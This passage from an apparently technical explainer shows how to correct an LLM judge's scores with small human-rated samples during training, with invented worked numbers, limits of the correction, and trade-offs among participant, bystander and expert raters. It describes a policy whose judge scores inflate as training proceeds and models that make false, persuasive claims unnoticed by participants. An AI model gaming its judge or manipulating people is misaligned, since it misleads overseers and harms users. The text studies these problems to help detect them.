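Suppose that at each stage of training the chair buyer, the judge alone scores 500 conversations, and people and the judge both score another 50. The numbers are invented.

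| Training step | Judge's mean | Judge-human gap | Corrected mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 200 | 6.9 | 0.8 | 6.1 |
| 400 | 7.8 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The standard error of the corrected mean depends on both samples. If the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 2.0 and the gap has one of 1.5, it is

√(2.0²/500 + 1.5²/50) = √(0.008 + 0.045) = 0.23

At step 400, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 5.45 to 6.35, well below the judge's 7.8. With the 50 human ratings alone, and the same standard deviation of 2.0 in human scores, the standard error would be 0.28. Adding the judge's scores therefore reduces the error about as much as 25 more human ratings would. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the small human sample, so having the judge score thousands more conversations would barely narrow the interval.

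Between steps 200 and 400, the gap widened by 1.1 points (interval 0.5 to 1.7), so the judge's score had clearly become more inflated. But the corrected mean rose by only 0.4 over the whole run (interval about −0.2 to 1.0), so the developer couldn't be sure that the policy had improved at all. With 200 rated conversations at each stage, that interval would narrow to between 0.02 and 0.78.

With two raters per conversation and five minutes per rating, the smaller design would take 25 hours of work. The developer could stop at step 200 and read the later conversations to find out what the judge had begun to overrate.

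### Limits of the correction

Judge scores need this correction even when they correlate strongly with human ratings. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated comparisons based on uncorrected judge scores. For many measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding was greatest when the judge agreed almost perfectly with people, probably because such a judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias towards one system looks statistically significant.

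Arawjo recommends the correction when the squared correlation between judge and human scores is at least 0.4, and considers the judge too poor to use when it is below 0.2. GPT-4's original scores for goal completion in SOTOPIA meet the 0.4 threshold (0.71 squared is 0.50). The squared correlation is 0.31 for its relationship scores, and below 0.2 for its scores on knowledge, secrets and social rules. Arawjo's software also does not report results with fewer than 15 human labels.

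Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

The correction also doesn't fix the reward, because a constant subtracted from every score cancels out of a GRPO update. The developer has to find which replies the judge overrates and then change the judge, the rubric or the training. Measuring exposure before training, as described earlier, can help the developer decide where to look first.

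### Participants, bystanders or experts

A correction can only make the judge's average score match the raters' average. For social goals, people with different roles in a conversation can give different ratings, and each may be right about something the others can't see.

The participant is the best source on how a conversation felt. In the peace-making scenario, only the hurt friend knows whether "it's fine, really" meant forgiveness. But during training the policy usually talks with another language model, so there is no human participant to ask. A developer would have to recruit people to talk with the policy, which takes longer than having them read transcripts. Participants are also the targets of any manipulation by the policy. In the political persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants hardly noticed when the model made more false claims. Asking participants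 again some weeks later would show whether they still felt helped or persuaded.

Bystanders who read the transcript are easier to recruit, and most of the human ratings in the SOTOPIA studies came from them. They can check whether the seller agreed to a price or a speaker was rude, and they have no stake in the result. But they have to guess at private feelings, and they may be impressed by the same warmth and polish that impress a model judge. They aren't always better than a model judge either. Arawjo cites a study by Kumar and colleagues in which language models judged empathy in text chats better than crowd workers did.

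Experts can recognise a false legal claim, a pressure tactic or a reply that comforts someone now but encourages a harmful habit. They cost more, and they can't know from their training how a particular person felt. The three legal experts in the mediation study agreed fairly well about the risk of litigation but poorly about how satisfied the parties were.

A developer training a support model could therefore ask participants whether they felt understood and have clinicians rate the advice. Averaging the two ratings would be a mistake, because a high score for feeling understood could hide dangerous advice.
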